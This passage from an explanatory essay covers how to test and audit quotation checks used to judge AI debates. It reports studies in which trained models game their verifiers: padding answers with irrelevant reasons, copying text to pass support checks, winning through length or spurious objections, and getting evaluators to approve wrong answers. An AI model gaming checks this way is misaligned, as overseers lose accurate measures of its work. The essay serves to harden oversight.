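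Elasky and colleagues propose measuring two more things before anyone relies on a debate: whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. In their experiments, debate helped only where both were true. Five pairings of models are too few to establish a rule, but the measurements take little effort.

### Labeling the cases

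At least two people should label every case independently, without seeing the check's result. Even the labels in published test sets can be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 fact-checking cases and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an automated fact-checker whose verdicts differed from the labels in 36 of 200 cases. On inspection, 32 of these differences probably came from faulty or debatable labels. Not counting those as errors would reduce the checker's error rate from 18% to about 2%.

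Two labelers can also make the same mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that people were about nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items than clear ones, so their errors tend to fall on the same cases. If the labelers disagree, a third person should read the source. If the wording supports both readings, the developers should put the case in a separate ambiguous group and report how the check handles that group.

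A test should report separate rates for false passes and false fails. If it contains 950 sound quotations and 50 forgeries, a check that accepts everything is 95% accurate even though it catches none of the forgeries.

The report should also include unresolved cases. Suppose a check rejects 270 of 300 forgeries and leaves the other 30 unresolved. The false-pass rate is 0% if the developers exclude those 30, but 10% if users treat unresolved quotations as acceptable. Developers should give both figures and say which one applies to how they will use the check.

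Researchers should also say whether any known fault in the check makes the reported rates too high or too low. During Naboulsi's study, his checker's web searches deteriorated and it began to miss works that existed, so he described the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. He contrasts this with a study by Ren and colleagues, whose detector missed 39% of the cheating that experts had confirmed, which makes that study's rates lower bounds. Any check that searches the web can deteriorate in the same way, and running the same small set of cases every week would reveal it.

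### How many cases are enough

Suppose that the check wrongly passes a fraction p of forgeries. The chance that it makes no mistake on n independent forgeries is (1 − p)^n. With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If the check passes none of 300 forgeries, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its false-pass rate is below about 1%. That limit rises quickly if the check passes a few forgeries.

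| Forgeries passed out of 300 | Upper limit on the false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

All 300 cases have to be forgeries. If a test has 300 quotations but only 30 are forged, a perfect result shows only that the false-pass rate is below 9.5%. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 forgeries come from ten documents, and the check fails on either all or none of the forgeries in each document, the test has only ten independent cases, and a perfect result shows only that the rate is below 26%.

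The number of sound quotations in the test should depend on how many checks a debate will use. If a judge makes sixteen checks and rejects a debater after any failure, the false-fail rate has to be below 0.32% for an honest debater to be wrongly rejected less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 935 sound quotations with no false fail. A judge who rechecks failures needs far fewer test quotations.

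These limits also apply only to cases like the ones in the test. A test on three hundred altered sentences from clean digital stories is weak evidence of how the check will perform on scanned engineering reports, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform on forgeries by a debater that has learned how the check works.

### Why debaters trained to win need a separate test

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those they receive after trained debaters have steered the argument. A low error rate on the normal questions is poor evidence of safety, because the debaters may concentrate on the small fraction that people get wrong. The same applies to testing a quotation check, because a trained debater may learn to use the one rare kind of forgery that the check passes. If that kind makes up 0.1% of all forgeries, a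 random sample of 300 forgeries has a 74% chance of including none of that kind.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a test on labeled cases can lead to choosing the wrong verifier. They studied verifiers that decide whether a model's answer to a math problem matches the known answer. Hand-written matching rules accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about 14% of right ones because of their format, much as an exact search can reject sound quotations. The rules rejected more right answers from stronger models.

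To recover some of those answers, the researchers had a small model recheck the ones the rules rejected. Extra training on labeled examples raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%. But a problem-solving model trained with this more accurate verifier reached a best average score of 55.6, compared with 57.3 when trained with the original. Some verifiers that did better on labeled cases were easier to exploit in training. Meaningless text could fool every verifier that wrote out its reasoning, while those that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

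Models have also exploited support checks. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that an automatic checker found supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check, so the model learned to copy and to write very little.

| | Before training | After training |
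|---|---|---|
| Sentences the checker found supported | 87.1% | 98.9% |
| Words copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| Average answer length | 74 words | 14 words |
| Expected answers included | 45.5% | 27.6% |

Copying is harmless in a debate, where the judge often wants exact quotation. It is more worrying that the checker's score approached 100% while the answers became less useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a similar problem with rewards for factual accuracy. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They reduced the problem by also rewarding detail and relevance.

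A debater could likewise pad its case with verified quotations that prove nothing. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this effect exactly in a simpler setting. They trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and software could compute the true reasons for every decision. One flawed check tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to explain the decision, so adding irrelevant reasons did not lower the score. Training with this check raised the model's score on it to 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight reasons when only three mattered. Training with the exact check raised the true score to 0.87.

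Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each check before training by giving it pairs of explanations and counting how often it scored the worse one higher. The flawed check did so 21% of the time. This test, together with a short trial run and a measure of whether a check scored too generously, predicted what kind of failure would follow, but did not reliably predict how severe the damage would be. Some imperfect checks did no harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Developers of a quotation check could use the same method by pairing a well-supported argument with a padded one and seeing which their check scores higher.

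A better checker helps but does not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the stronger of two checkers agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, but the panel still rejected 15–28% of the points that this checker newly credited as training went on.

An opponent may also help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the solver argued alone, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The team thinks players will probably exploit the judge unless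 someone restricts them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic ended up winning through spurious objections. Both debaters have a similar incentive to exploit a quotation check, since one gains from false passes and the other from false fails.

Developers should train debaters against a fixed copy of the check, pausing periodically to have people label random samples of the quotations it passed and of those it rejected. If the pass rate rises while the share of sound quotations does not, the debaters have probably found a weakness in the check. The developers can repair it and add the new forgeries to their test set, but they need fresh cases to measure the repaired check. They also have to repeat this process whenever they retrain the debaters.

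### Rechecking quotations in use

No advance test can cover every later trick, so someone should recheck some of the quotations that pass. Suppose that a slower method, such as a person reading the source, rechecks 5% of them at random and catches 90% of the faults. A faulty quotation that passed the first check then has a 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% chance of discovery. If cheating gains the debater G and discovery costs it a penalty P, cheating stops paying only when

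0.045 × P > G, or P > 22 × G

The figure is about 21 if discovery also cancels the gain. The required penalty falls as auditors check more.

| Share of passed quotes rechecked | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 111 times the gain |
| 5% | 4.5% | 22 times |
| 20% | 18% | 5.6 times |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1 times |

Choosing which quotations to recheck can achieve the same reduction without extra work. If each debate has twenty quotations, rechecking 5% of them means reading one per debate on average. An auditor who always reads the quotation on which the verdict depends does no more work but has a 90% chance of catching a decisive forgery. This requires the judge to say which quotation decided the verdict. Some random checks are still necessary, because a debater could spread a deception over several quotations that each look unimportant.

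Only canceling the benefit of cheating is a weak deterrent when cheating is rarely discovered. Naboulsi notes that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, began giving a score of zero to coding attempts it flagged as cheating. Under that rule, a model that would have failed anyway loses nothing by cheating.

Penalties affect a model's behavior only if they feed back into its training. In training, a debater would escape a penalty for about 21 forgeries for every one the 5% audit caught. Still, a small share of reliable answers can have a large effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to get an evaluator to approve wrong solutions, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. That experiment corrected the evaluator rather than penalizing the model,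 so it does not show that a 1% audit with penalties would work.

Even if nobody is training the debater, an audit measures what share of passed quotations are faulty. Finding no faults in a random recheck of 300 passed quotations would put that share below about 1.1%, allowing for the tenth of faults that the auditor misses. The share depends partly on how often debaters submit forgeries, so it can rise even if the check has not changed.

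### What penalties do to honest debaters

A penalty of 22 times the gain from a successful deception (G) applies to accidental errors as well as forgeries. At that level, a debater loses an average of G for every faulty quotation that passes the first check. If an honest debater has twenty quotations pass the check in each debate, and 2% of them contain an undetected slip, it loses an average of 0.4 × G per debate. If the slower method also wrongly flags 1% of sound quotations, the honest debater loses about another 0.2 × G.

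A debater can avoid these losses by quoting less, but the judge would then have less evidence. When Pham and colleagues penalized a model for copying, it copied less, but the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.1% to 64.5%. Their penalty was for copying rather than for errors, but a debater penalized for misquoting could also respond by quoting less. Honest debaters already lose many debates by failing to use good evidence, so a harsh penalty could cause more wrong verdicts than it prevents.

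The safer response to a single fault is to remove the quotation and have a new judge decide the debate without it. Heavier penalties should require a pattern, because forgeries nearly always help the debater who makes them, while accidental errors should sometimes hurt. If accidental errors were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of ten in a row all helping would be 1 in 1,024. But honest debaters probably also misread sources in their own favor, so auditors should first measure how one-sided the errors are in trial debates where nobody has a reason to cheat. Letting debaters withdraw mistaken quotations without penalty before the audit would also encourage them to correct their errors honestly.

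### When the judge should abstain

When a verdict depends on a quotation that the check cannot confirm or rule out, the judge may do better to give no answer. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a way to decide when a model judge should abstain. Developers measure the judge's confidence on labeled cases and set a threshold so that verdicts above it agree with most human labelers at a chosen rate. Below the threshold, the judge abstains or passes the case to a stronger judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search for factual questions. If the judge's confidence is low, it searches first and sends the case to a person only if its confidence is still low.

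The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong verdict does twenty times as much harm as leaving the question open, the judge should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 20. For the bridge, the ratio might be 1,000 to 1. If that verdict rests on a single quotation, catching all 300 forgeries in a test doesn't show that the check is good enough. The check would have to catch about 3,000 forgeries without missing one, and they would have to resemble the ones a dishonest debater would submit.

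A confidence threshold has the same weakness as the original test, because trained debaters may find claims on which the checker is confident and wrong. The judge should therefore also abstain, regardless of the checker's confidence score, when the verdict depends on a kind of document that the test did not include or when someone has retrained the debaters since the last test.

A debate is useless if the judge abstains too often. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues accept that the debate protocol will not answer some questions, so it remains safe but helps only with the others. Developers should report how often the judge abstains alongside her error rate, since a judge can look very accurate by answering only easy questions. They should also record which debater's evidence caused each abstention, to find out whether losing debaters are citing unclear sources to force a draw.
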